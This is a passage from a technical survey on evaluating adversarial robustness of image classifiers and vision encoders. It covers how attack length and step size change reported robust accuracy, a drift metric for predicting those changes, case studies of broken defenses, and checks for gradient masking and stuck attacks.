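Al-Najjar and Jelasity ran one 100-step attack on each of eight models, trained on four image datasets. Variant A+ ended 0.01 to 0.70 points above targeted APGD in one-eighth to one-fifth of the time. On four more models, they gave the untargeted attacks five restarts, and the speedup fell below twofold.

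They suggest using the new variants inside AutoAttack, but that would save almost no time. On one CIFAR-10 model, running targeted APGD after ordinary untargeted DLR took 2,092 seconds and left robust accuracy at 67.27%. Running it after Variant A+ took 2,080 seconds and left robust accuracy at 67.25%. The targeted runs still have to attack every image that survives the first attack, so the new variant saves time only when it replaces the targeted runs.

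### How much of the saving is better direction

Al-Najjar and Jelasity, and separately Pan and colleagues, tested that same CIFAR-10 model, a 28-layer network that classifies 92.44% of unchanged images correctly, so their results can be placed side by side. The first three rows come from the 2026 experiments, with the amount of computation inferred from the number of steps. The other three come from the tests of constraint relaxation.

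| Attack | Robust accuracy (%) | Forward passes per image | Backward passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy, one run | 70.28 | about 100 | about 100 |
| APGD on DLR, one run | 68.23 | about 100 | about 100 |
| Variant A+, one run | 67.44 | about 100 | about 100 |
| Constraint relaxation | 67.21 | 118 | 72 |
| Targeted APGD on DLR | 67.35 | 646 | 639 |
| AutoAttack | 67.31 | 5,338 | 1,322 |

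Running only targeted APGD takes 1,285 passes per image, about a fifth of AutoAttack's 6,660, and raises the result by 0.04 points. The attacks it leaves out break almost nothing on this model, but the gradient-masking example shows that leaving them out can go badly wrong on other models.

Variant A+ cuts computation by another factor of about six compared with targeted APGD, but its result is about 0.1 points weaker. This reduction does come from a better starting direction, since ordinary APGD on DLR also gives every image its full 100 steps, uses the same computation and ends 0.8 points higher than Variant A+. The better start closes most of the gap between one run and nine.

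Constraint relaxation takes about as much compute as Variant A+ and ends with accuracy 0.2 points lower, the best result in the table. On this model it uses 35 times less compute than AutoAttack. Leaving out the other attacks accounts for a factor of about five. The remaining factor of seven comes from a mix of well-chosen target classes, larger early steps and early stopping on hard images, whose effects the published tests don't separate. Relaxing the bound itself probably accounts for the 0.2-point drop in accuracy but hardly any of the speedup.

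## Robustness numbers that fell when attacks ran longer

On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, a single 100-step run of APGD ended within about three points of the best known result. Other models take longer to break. Two well-known robustness numbers for such models came from 10-step attacks, and both fell sharply when other researchers ran longer attacks.

### Adversarial logit pairing

Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) adds a term to adversarial training that penalises the squared difference between the network's logits on each training image and on an adversarial version of it, so the network learns to respond to both in the same way. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) reported 27.9% robust accuracy against targeted attacks on ImageNet at a bound of 16/255, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training alone.

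Their attacks took at most 10 steps and changed each colour value by no more than 2 levels per step, for a maximum total of 20 levels. The permitted range is 32 levels wide, so a search that started at one edge could not have reached the other.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the models released with the published code for that defense. Raising PGD from the code's default of 20 steps to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. Their own targeted PGD, run for up to 1,000 steps, produced the attacker's chosen class on 98.6% of the images and left 0.6% correctly classified. An untargeted version left 0.1% correctly classified.

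They also plotted the loss on individual images for the ALP network and an undefended one. The attack generally needed more steps on the ALP network, but at this bound it still reduced both networks to roughly 0% accuracy.

Kannan and colleagues said their published figure of 27.9% came from different, unreleased models, so the drop to 0.6% doesn't isolate the effect of running the attack longer. The change from 20 steps to 100 in the original code is better evidence of that effect, but Engstrom and colleagues give no exact accuracies for it.

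### ADP, one change at a time

The record is more detailed for ADP, the ensemble defense that trains its sub-models to disagree about the wrong classes. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes attacks on the released three-model ensemble at ε = 0.01, starting from the original test and strengthening it in stages:

| Attack | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps of ε/10 (original test) | 48 |
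| Steps three times as large | 26 |
| 50 steps | 20 |
| 250 steps | 10 |
| 250 steps, repeated three times | 7 |
| B&B attack added | 5 |
| B&B attack repeated on the survivors | 0 |

A single run of PGD eventually lowered accuracy by 38 points, 22 of which came from using larger steps, without extra computation. The larger steps total 3ε instead of ε, enough to cross the whole permitted range. An attack can therefore stop too soon because its steps are too small or too few.

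The rest of the curve shows how hard it is to tell when PGD has converged. Increasing the steps from 10 to 50 lowered accuracy by 6 points, and increasing them from 50 to 250 lowered it by another 10. Running PGD beyond 250 steps made no difference, but the Brendel and Bethge (B&B) attack still made the model misclassify every remaining image. B&B starts from a heavily altered image that the model already misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. The last few points of accuracy therefore reflected a failure of PGD that more steps would not have fixed.

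The original results already gave good reason to run the attack for longer, because ADP without adversarial training looked about as robust as an adversarially trained model. The re-evaluation compares ADP's 30.4% at ε = 0.02 with the adversarially trained model's 27.8% and describes ADP's lead as unlikely to be right. However, in the tables that Pang and colleagues published, those two figures come from different attacks. Under PGD, the adversarially trained model led by 32.8% to 30.4%. Under BIM, which is PGD without the random start, ADP led by 31.0% to 27.8%.

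Pang and colleagues also ran the Carlini-Wagner attack for 1,000 steps and reported a separate accuracy for each of three penalty weights, from 80.6% at c = 0.001 to 25.6% at c = 0.1. If they kept c fixed in each test, as the table suggests, these figures depend largely on how much change to the input each weight allowed. The figures don't measure robust accuracy at any particular ε, so they can't confirm the PGD result.

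Changing an attack sometimes lowers the measured accuracy more than running it longer does. The same re-evaluation covers an ensemble based on error-correcting codes, whose reported accuracy was 57% at ε = 0.031. Removing some numerically unstable operations and switching to the margin loss brought that below 20%. Attacking each of the nine wrong classes from five starting points, 45 runs in total, then brought it below 5%.

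### Ten steps against 200 on 42 encoders

If every model's robustness fell by the same amount under a longer attack, short attacks would overstate robustness but still rank the models correctly. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* on 42 pretrained vision encoders, which turn pictures into lists of features that other systems can use. The encoders had no defense against attacks. Huang and colleagues left each encoder unchanged, trained a linear classifier on its features for 100 ImageNet classes, and attacked 994 pictures under an ℓ2 bound of 0.25.

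One comparison ran PGD for 10 steps and for 200. Both attacks used two step sizes, ε/4 and ε/10, with five starts for each step size, so the iteration budgets were 100 and 2,000 steps per image.

Their survival measure differs slightly from robust accuracy. It covers only pictures that the model classified correctly before the attack. A picture survives if its true class still has a higher logit than the class that ranked second on the original picture, so it can count as a survivor even if a third class now has the highest logit.

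Survival fell from 60.1% to 8.4% for ViT-B/16, a widely used transformer network, but by only 2.0 points for DINO ViT-S/16, a smaller transformer trained without labels. Of the 42 encoders, 29 lost at least 10 points and 17 lost at least 20.

Survival rates under the short attack did not predict which encoders would lose most when the attack ran longer. Spearman's rank correlation between survival at 10 steps and the size of the later fall was −0.006. This correlation is 1 if two measures put the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

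### Slack, shortfall and drift

Huang and colleagues found a much better predictor in data that the short attack already produces. For one picture, let M be the true class's lead over the fixed rival, in logits. Let L be the largest drop in that lead that the gradient at the original picture predicts within the bound. Under an ℓ2 bound, L is ε times the length of the gradient. Let D₁ be the actual drop after one full step along the gradient, and D the largest drop that the attack finds. Then

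- slack: λ = M / L
- shortfall: κ = (L − D₁) / L
- drift: ρ = (D − D₁) / L

Slack compares the lead with the predicted drop. Shortfall is the part of the predicted drop that a single step fails to produce, and drift is the further drop that the iterative attack finds. The lead that remains after the attack is M − D. Dividing it by L gives

m = λ + κ − 1 − ρ

and the picture survives if m is above zero. Slack and shortfall don't depend on the number of steps, so a longer attack can change the result only by increasing drift.

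Suppose the true class leads by 6 logits and the gradient predicts that one full step will lower this lead by 3. The step actually lowers it by 1.8, and the 10-step attack lowers it by 5.4. As multiples of the predicted drop, slack is 2.0, shortfall is 0.4 and drift is 1.2, so the remaining margin is 2.0 + 0.4 − 1 − 1.2 = 0.2 and the image is still classified correctly. If 200 steps lower the lead by 6.3 logits instead, drift rises to 1.5, the margin falls to −0.1 and the image is misclassified.

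A second picture with slack 1.2 and no shortfall or drift would also have a margin of 0.2 after the short attack. But the gradient's prediction would be accurate there and the iterative attack would add nothing, so there is less reason to expect 200 steps to break it.

The results support this distinction. On one encoder, Huang and colleagues looked at surviving and broken pictures whose shortfall and drift nearly cancelled out, leaving almost no net effect on the margin. Of the 12 pictures with low values of both, 11 survived the 200-step attack, compared with 6 of the 18 with high values. These groups are small, but a larger test on five encoders gave a similar result. Among pictures that had survived 200 steps, a 500-step attack broke none of the 478 with shortfall and drift both below 0.3, but 79 of the 283 with both above 0.7.

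Drift probably works as a warning because it reflects how much the attack had to change direction. On 600 images, Huang and colleagues separated the drop caused by moving along the first gradient from the drop caused by moving at right angles to it. The second drop had a rank correlation of 0.98 with drift. An attack needs more steps when the best direction keeps changing, because it has to follow a curved path.

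To compare encoders, they used the median drift over each encoder's pictures after the short attack. Its rank correlation with the later fall was +0.811. Here are the eight encoders that they also chose for a test with more classes:

| Encoder | Median drift at 10 steps | Fall from 10 to 200 steps (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DINO ViT-S/16 | 0.16 | 2.0 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.18 | 3.4 |
| DINOv2 ViT-S/14 | 0.41 | 11.4 |
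| DeiT3 ViT-B/16 | 0.43 | 15.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.49 | 17.6 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.57 | 30.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.68 | 51.7 |
| Swin-B | 0.94 | 45.4 |

Only the last two are out of order, a closer match than in the full set of 42. The correlation was 0.88 on 11 encoders left out of the main test, 0.82 under a small ℓ∞ bound, and 0.72 when the short attack used one start per step size instead of five. Because many of the encoders are closely related, Huang and colleagues also resampled whole families of them, which gave a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.95. Drift is clearly informative, but its accuracy on an unfamiliar family of models is uncertain.

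Drift is more useful for judging whether a short attack's result will hold under a longer attack than for judging robustness, since low drift doesn't make a model robust. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Swin-B in two ways. One method reduced drift by about 1.0 but also reduced slack by 0.6, and survival under a 50-step attack rose by 7.5 points. The other reduced drift by only about half as much but preserved slack, and survival rose by 25.7 points.

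### Choosing which models to attack for longer

The short attacks took 2.15 GPU-hours and the long ones 41.03. The main text gives these figures as totals for all the encoders, but an appendix gives them as the range for a single encoder. The main text is probably right, because the long attacks took about 19 times as many GPU-hours, which is close to the twentyfold difference in steps.

Suppose an evaluator wants to find the 17 of 42 encoders that lose at least 20 points, but has enough compute to run the long attack on only 11. If the evaluator chooses the 11 with the highest drift, all 11 are among the 17. Choosing the 11 with the highest survival after 10 steps finds 5, barely more than the 4.5 expected from a random choice. If every encoder needed the same compute to attack, running the short test on all 42 and the long test on 11 would take about 13 GPU-hours.

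The other six fragile encoders would keep their inflated scores. Even retesting 21 encoders chosen by drift would find only 15 of the 17 fragile ones. Drift is therefore a good way to decide what to test first, but a published ranking still requires running the long attack on every model near the top.

### When a short run can rank models

The correlation of −0.006 concerns the size of the fall, not the final order, so it doesn't show that short attacks can't rank models at all. A model that starts 40 points ahead and falls 20 points more than its rival still finishes ahead.

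Huang and colleagues also attacked the encoders with APGD on cross-entropy, at 10 and 100 steps, and counted any wrong label as a success. They list both results for 11 encoders. The rank correlation between the 10-step and 100-step results works out at about 0.85, and only 8 of the 55 pairs of encoders change order. DINO ViT-S/16 comes first at both step counts, and CLIP ViT-B/16 comes last.

Some of the reversals are large, though. ConvNeXt-Small led ResNet-18 by 55.5% to 39.8% after 10 steps, but trailed it by 28.0% to 38.1% after 100. On these encoders, a 10-step attack could separate strong models from weak ones, but even a 15-point lead could reverse. A short run ranks two models correctly only if the lead is larger than the extra points the leading model loses in a longer run.

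An evaluator can estimate those falls by running the long attack on a random sample. Running twenty times as many steps on a twentieth of the pictures takes as much compute as running the short attack on all of them. With 994 pictures, the sample would contain about 50. A fall of 50 percentage points would then mean about 25 newly broken pictures, but a fall of two points would mean only one, so the sample is too small for close comparisons.

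Some recent papers justify a short attack by showing that their results level off as the number of steps increases. *AERIAL* (2026), a study of networks that classify brain recordings, ran a pilot test with 10, 20 and 50 steps of PGD, found an average robust accuracy of 37.36% each time, and used 20 steps. *A Step Towards Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also used 20 steps, because accuracy levelled off around there with a perturbation bound of 2/255.

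This is much better than choosing a number by habit, and it means that 20 steps were unlikely to be too few in the pilot test. But the result applies only to the model, bound and step size used in the pilot. A new defense may need far more steps than that model, just as ALP needed far more than an undefended network.

### AutoAttack with 40 steps

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) proposes replacing the final layer of a defended network with one that compares an image's features with a typical example of each class. To save compute, Wang tested this with a shortened AutoAttack, cutting the gradient attacks from 100 steps to 40 and leaving out FAB, and used a quarter of the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test images.

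Leaving out FAB probably weakens the evaluation only slightly on adversarially trained models, and APGD adapts its step sizes to the 40-step limit. Wang acknowledges that the shorter attacks will fail on some borderline images, and estimates that the resulting scores are about 0.5 points higher than those on the RobustBench leaderboard.

Wang argues that this doesn't affect the comparison because every model faced the same attacks, but that assumes the shorter attacks inflated every score equally. The leaderboard has scores only for the original models, so the 0.5-point estimate doesn't cover inflation in the modified models' scores. The new layer switches abruptly, which Wang acknowledges interferes with gradient attacks. Wang therefore attacks smoother substitute models and transfers the results, but the modified models might still need more than 40 steps.

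On CIFAR-10, the reported improvements range from 1.6 to 5.6 points, so an extra error of half a point wouldn't erase them. On CIFAR-100, two of the three improvements are only 0.8 and 0.4 points, or about 20 and 10 of the 2,500 test images. Both could be explained if the modified models' robustness is overstated slightly more than that of the unmodified models, so those two results need testing with the full 100 steps on the whole test set.

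### Whether the encoder result applies to defended ensembles

Longer attacks also affect ensembles very unevenly. In the MORA experiments, more PGD steps lowered the published figure for a three-model ADP ensemble by more than 20 points, but lowered the figure for a five-model DVERGE ensemble by only about one. Short attacks therefore can't reliably compare these defenses. Drift might help identify ensembles like ADP, since conflicting sub-model gradients could also make an attack keep changing direction, but none of the studies covered here measured drift on ensembles.

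The encoder experiments are a weak guide to how well it would work. Their ℓ∞ bound was 0.375/255, less than a tenth of the usual ImageNet bound, because a larger one would have left the undefended encoders with almost no accuracy to lose. When Huang and colleagues raised the bound to 1/255, median survival after 10 steps was about 6%, and the correlation between drift and the later fall dropped to 0.39.

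They also tested four adversarially trained encoders at the small ℓ2 bound. None lost any accuracy between 10 and 200 steps, because they were far from failing at that bound. It is unknown whether drift would predict how much accuracy they lose at a bound large enough for the attack to succeed on a substantial share of images. Huang and colleagues say that a broader set of adversarially trained encoders still needs testing.

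The combining rule can also make all three ratios unreliable, because each is divided by L, which depends on the gradient at the original picture. That gradient is close to zero when an ensemble averages probabilities and every sub-model is very confident. Huang and colleagues exclude pictures whose gradient is numerically zero, but under majority voting this would exclude almost every picture. An evaluator could calculate drift from summed logits instead, but that would measure a slightly different ensemble.

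Even if drift worked perfectly on ensembles, it would only predict what happens when the same attack runs longer. On the five-model DVERGE ensemble, it could have correctly predicted that PGD had little left to gain, but it would have missed most of the error, which appeared only under a different attack.

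## How to tell a converged attack from a stuck one

PGD levelled off well above the best known result on the five-model DVERGE ensemble, but its convergence curve alone could not have shown that gap. An attack's curve can be flat because its gradient gives no useful direction or because it has already broken every image it could, so an evaluator needs other evidence to tell the two apart.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists checks for this purpose, each of which would have revealed a flaw in some published evaluation. According to the guide, a useless defense could probably pass every check, and some of the strongest defenses known at the time failed at least one.

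### What a plateau leaves open

The guide's basic convergence check is to double the number of steps. If the attack then breaks more images, the original run was too short. According to the guide, gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though it cites a case that needed a million. ADP's 10-step result would probably have failed the doubling check, because its accuracy kept falling until about 250 steps.

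Doubling the iterations can't reveal that an attack is stuck in a loop or has a zero gradient. New starting points may help with a loop, but not if the gradient is useless everywhere near the image. Doubling is also a weak check on small test sets. With 128 images, each one accounts for about 0.8 percentage points of accuracy, so a doubling that would lower accuracy by half a point on the full test set may well not change the result for a single image.

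*Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that accuracy levels off between 500 and 1,000 steps and takes this as a sign that the evaluation is robust. The plateau rules out little besides a run that was too short. The paper's better evidence is that AutoAttack, which includes the gradient-free Square Attack, left accuracy close to what a purely gradient-based attack did.

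Agreement between attacks means little if they are likely to fail for the same reason, so the guide recommends pairing PGD with a different kind of attack instead of BIM, which is very similar to PGD. Changing only the loss may not be enough. On the DVERGE ensemble, PGD and C&W ended within two points of each other, but both were more than 12 points above MORA.

The record of a single run can reveal some failures that the final accuracy hides:

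- If the gradient is exactly zero, the attack has no direction to follow.
- If the loss jumps up and down, the steps may be too large or the gradient unreliable.
- If the loss is still rising at the last step, the run was too short.
- If the attack fooled the model at step 30 but returned a later picture that doesn't, the code has counted a success as a failure.

These signs may all be absent when the search climbs smoothly to a poor maximum, as PGD can do when it neglects a confident sub-model.

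### Attacks that have to succeed

Some checks change the problem to one whose answer the evaluator already knows. The simplest is to loosen the perturbation bound. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ bound of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every picture into the same uniform grey. A deterministic classifier must give all of these the same label, so on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes have equally many test pictures, it can get at most 10% right. At a bound of 1, the attacker can replace any picture with any other, so accuracy should be 0%. An attack that leaves accuracy above these limits has missed adversarial examples that certainly exist.

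*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of networks that detect marks on ballots, found an example of a stuck attack. With the bound at 255/255, one network kept 16% accuracy under an iterative attack with momentum. On another network, a single-step attack reduced accuracy to 0%, but the iterative attacks did not. This is a second warning sign, because an iterative attack can make any change that a single step can.

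A paper's published figures are sometimes enough to show that its evaluation went wrong, as with the defense described in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024). The evaluation code had a bug, and changing one line reduced the model's accuracy to 0%.

An attack can pass the unbounded test by reducing accuracy to 0% and still miss adversarial examples within 8/255, because the model's gradients may be useless close to the original image and useful further away. Plotting accuracy at several bounds helps somewhat, since accuracy should never rise as the bound grows and a very slow decline is suspicious.

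*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* describes a test that keeps the bound and creates known adversarial examples within it. For each picture, the test replaces the defended network's last layer with a new two-class layer, trained to put the picture and points near it in one class and a few chosen points at the edge of the bound in the other. The chosen points are adversarial examples by construction, so an adequate attack should find one almost every time. The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defenses failed this test, while stronger attacks that broke those defenses passed it.

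A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because the planted examples may be easier to find than the natural ones. The test can also miss a fault in the part it replaces. In an ensemble that averages probabilities, for example, much of PGD's difficulty comes from the softmax and the combining rule, which follow the last layer. An evaluator would have to keep the softmax and the combining rule when building the new layers.

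### Attacks without gradients

An attacker who can compute gradients can do everything an attacker without them can, so gradient attacks should do better. The guide treats the opposite result as strong evidence of gradient masking. It recommends comparing the results image by image, since there should be very few images that only the gradient-free attack breaks. Those images are worth studying because they may show why the gradient attack failed on them.

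Gradient masking doesn't affect Square Attack, as Andriushchenko and colleagues note, but gradient-free attacks can fail for other reasons. According to the guide, the most common cause is a randomized model. Square Attack, for example, keeps a change only if the loss improves, and on a randomized model the loss can improve by chance.

A related check is to craft adversarial examples on a similar, undefended network and try them on the defended one. If they succeed more often than a direct attack, the direct attack is weak. Random sampling within the bound is a cruder test. Any success on images that survived the gradient attack suggests that the gradient attack is stuck, but random sampling finds so few adversarial examples that its failure is almost no evidence of convergence.

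*Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) ran five of these checks on one defense, taking the list from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| More steps help | Accuracy was 76.81% after 1 step of PGD and 44.83% after 40 |
| Direct attack beats transferred one | 44.83% against 70.13% |
| Unbounded attack succeeds | 0% |
| Random points break nothing new | No success in 100,000 points per surviving picture |
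| Larger bounds help | 44.83%, 26.59%, 14.66% and 8.12% at 8, 16, 32 and 64 levels |

The defense passed all five checks, and the paper concludes that it doesn't mask its gradients. Yet accuracy under AutoAttack was only 39.43%, so the PGD figure was at least 5.4 points too high. The checks are designed to detect severe masking, and a defense can pass them even when its reported robustness is off by more than the gap between many competing defenses. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) similarly criticizes most such tests for giving a yes-or-no result that ignores the degree of masking, and proposes several metrics that measure it and take little compute.

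### What AutoAttack warns about

AutoAttack automates a few checks. Its code prints a warning in five situations:

1. The model gives different outputs when it sees the same picture twice.
2. The outputs look like probabilities instead of logits.
3. The gradient is zero for some pictures.
4. The model appears to run an optimization of its own while classifying.
5. Square Attack breaks pictures that the other attacks missed.

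These warnings are useful, but none of them tests for convergence. APGD monitors its loss only to steer the search, and the code doesn't check whether a longer run would succeed on more images. To find out, an evaluator has to rerun the attack with a larger iteration budget.

Following the first warning's advice to use the randomized version of AutoAttack can also weaken the test. Croce and Hein's experiments on randomized defenses included a shortened Square Attack, but the packaged version runs only APGD on its two losses. An evaluator who switches to it therefore loses the gradient-free attack and the fifth warning, which depends on that attack.

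### A front end that misleads AutoAttack

In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) built models on which most of these checks fail. They put a small denoising network, the front end, before an ordinary classifier. With the classifier frozen, they adversarially trained the front end for at most one pass through the data at a very low learning rate.

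The front end adds a small correction to the image, so its output is almost the same as its input. It is fully differentiable and has none of the components that usually make gradients unusable. Boytsov and colleagues looked for numerical faults and found none, and they don't explain in detail how the gradient masking arises.

A function can mislead a gradient attack even if it hardly changes the picture. For example, f(x) = x + 0.001 · sin(10,000x) never differs from x by more than 0.001, but its slope, 1 + 10 · cos(10,000x), swings between −9 and 11. An attack that follows gradients through f will therefore often move a pixel the wrong way.

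An attacker who knows this can ignore the front end when computing the gradient. The next table gives percentage accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. Both attacks used five restarts, with 50 steps for PGD and 10 for the attack that bypassed the front end. The last two models choose at random among three networks each time they process an image.

| Model | No attack | PGD | Square Attack | PGD bypassing the front end |
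|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 91 | 0 | 1 | – |
| ResNet-18 with front end | 91 | 88 | 1 | 0 |
| Three ResNet-18s, random choice | 92 | 2 | 76 | – |
| Three with front ends, random choice | 91 | 89 | 74 | 3 |

The front end stops PGD but not Square Attack. Choosing randomly among the three networks stops Square Attack but not PGD, because the networks are similar enough that PGD's adversarial examples fool all of them. Together they stop both attacks, even though the model is still almost defenseless.

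AutoAttack's gradient attacks did better than PGD on the single network with a front end, but they still left accuracy at 75%. Square Attack then lowered it to 1%, which shows that the gradient attacks were stuck. On the randomized ensemble, the two APGD attacks with averaged gradients, followed by Square Attack, left accuracy at 70%.

The choice of gradient-free attack matters too. On ImageNet, a vision transformer with a front end kept 48% accuracy under AutoAttack's gradient attacks. It kept 62% under a version of PGD that estimates gradients from the model's outputs, which would have given no reason to suspect that the gradient attacks were stuck, but only 21% under Square Attack.

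The most extreme result came from a classifier that had already been adversarially trained at a small bound of 2/255. These are the accuracies as Boytsov and colleagues added one attack after another, again at 8/255:

| Attacks so far | Single network (%) | Randomized ensemble (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2 | 94.4 |
| Gradient attacks | 92.4 | 92.4 |
| + Square Attack | 41.0 | 90.8 |
| Examples transferred from the classifier alone | 15.2 | 18.2 |

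Square Attack lowers accuracy by an obvious 51 points on the single network. It lowers accuracy by only 1.6 points on the ensemble, and an evaluator might well report 90.8% for a model whose true robust accuracy is at most about 18%.

Randomness alone doesn't defeat AutoAttack. Boytsov and colleagues also built randomized ensembles from three different architectures without front ends. Plain PGD left about 65% accuracy on these, but AutoAttack, which averages its gradients, left between 29% and 47%, slightly below the average PGD left on the member networks. The other ensembles were so hard to judge because they combined randomness with masking.

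Testing larger perturbation bounds would still have shown that the attack was failing. As the bound grew, accuracy fell much more slowly on the models with front ends than on ordinary adversarially trained ones, and it didn't reach zero even at a bound of 1. This check requires no knowledge of the defense, but it doesn't show how to fix the attack.

### The dispute over a multi-resolution defense

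*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed the defense mentioned earlier that combines predictions from several layers of one network. The defense stacks noisy copies of the image at four resolutions and classifies them together. Its combining rule, CrossMax, first subtracts each layer's highest logit from all that layer's logits, then subtracts each class's highest remaining value across the layers from all that class's values. It then scores each class by its third-highest value across the layers.

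Only a few layers determine each score at any moment, and which layers these are changes as the attacker alters the image. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this, since the attacker must then keep adjusting to different layers. It also means that the direction a gradient attack follows may be out of date after one step.

The reported robust accuracy was about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training, and 78% and 51% with it. These figures came from the randomized version of AutoAttack, run on 128 images for CIFAR-10 and 512 for CIFAR-100. With 128 images, sampling error alone is about 8 percentage points either way.

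Their tables contain a sign that the attack hadn't finished. The 48% is the model's accuracy when it classifies the attacked pictures again, but accuracy had already fallen to 37% during the attack. The most likely explanation is that many pictures fooled the model on one random draw and not on the next. Either figure is a defensible measure of a randomized model, but the 11-point gap suggests that the attack was stopping at pictures that barely crossed the boundary.

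Fort and Lakshminarayanan considered gradient masking very unlikely because of an ablation in which they changed parts of CrossMax and measured accuracy again. In a similar test on ten separate networks, at a bound of 4/255, accuracy was 22% with the two subtractions in one order and 0% with them in the other. But an ablation measured with the same attacks can't rule gradient masking in or out, because accuracy rises whether a step removes adversarial examples or only hides them from the attack.

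They also pointed out that attacks on the model produced changes people could interpret, and proposed that models with this property tend to be robust. In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), Zhang and colleagues challenged the robustness claim, reporting accuracy near zero. Those first results were invalid, as Fort (2025) explains in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the bound from the previous round's output instead of the original picture. The changes therefore grew to about 16 levels after two rounds and 24 after three, and could reach 160.

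Zhang and colleagues acknowledged and corrected the error. With the bound enforced, the strengthened attack described earlier reduced accuracy to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100, compared with 62% and 48% under AutoAttack. They also ran the planted-example test, with a pass rate of only 60%.

Fort objects that they attacked a demonstration model, and reports a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger one. The two results are compatible because they concern different models. Fort gives no exact figure, but "above 20%" is presumably well below the 46% to 48% in the original tables, so even Fort's result suggests that AutoAttack greatly overestimated the defense's robustness.

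Fort also argues that some successful attacks change what people see. At a lecture, most of the audience agreed with the model that an altered picture of a house showed a road and that an altered picture of the sea showed a mountain. If this were common, robust accuracy at 8/255 would count some reasonable answers as errors. Two pictures and a short list of possible answers are weak evidence for that, and the argument is irrelevant to whether AutoAttack had converged.

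### From speed to trust

If a model's accuracy is lower under a fast attack than under a slow one, with the same images and perturbation bound, the slow attack overestimates robust accuracy by at least the difference. On the eight-model GAL ensemble, accuracy is 24.7 points lower under MORA than under PGD, so the PGD figure is too high by at least that much. This holds even if the speed comparison was unfair, as long as MORA's perturbations stay within the bound. Measuring perturbations against the original images checks this condition, and would have caught the error in the first attack on the multi-resolution defense.

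If a fast attack and a slow one end at the same accuracy, the slow one wasted compute, but its result is just as good. A fast attack that reaches 40% in 10 steps and stays there until step 500 probably didn't stop too soon, but it may still be stuck. A fast attack can also end at a higher accuracy than a slow one, in which case the slow attack's result is better. MORA without reweighing seems to have ended higher on some ensembles after leading for the first 10 steps.

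Similar final results from two attacks are more convincing if the attacks work differently, but both can still be wrong. On the randomized ensemble built from the adversarially trained classifier, adding Square Attack to the gradient attacks changed the result by less than two points, and the combined figure was still more than 70 points too high. Each attack had failed for a different reason. The attack that exposed the error relied on the fact that the defense's front end hardly changes the image, which no convergence curve could have revealed.

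Only certification gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. One common method calculates, layer by layer, a range that each logit cannot leave whatever change the attacker makes within the allowed limit. If the true class's lowest possible logit is above every rival's highest, no adversarial example exists for that picture. If the ranges overlap, the picture may still be robust, because the calculated ranges are usually wider than the real ones. Suppose 55 of 100 pictures survive every attack and a certificate covers 30 of them. The true robust accuracy on these pictures, though not necessarily on others, is then between 30% and 55%, and better attacks or tighter certificates could narrow the range. According to the guide, most certification methods need a network designed for them. Such networks often have far less estimated robustness than the best uncertified defenses.
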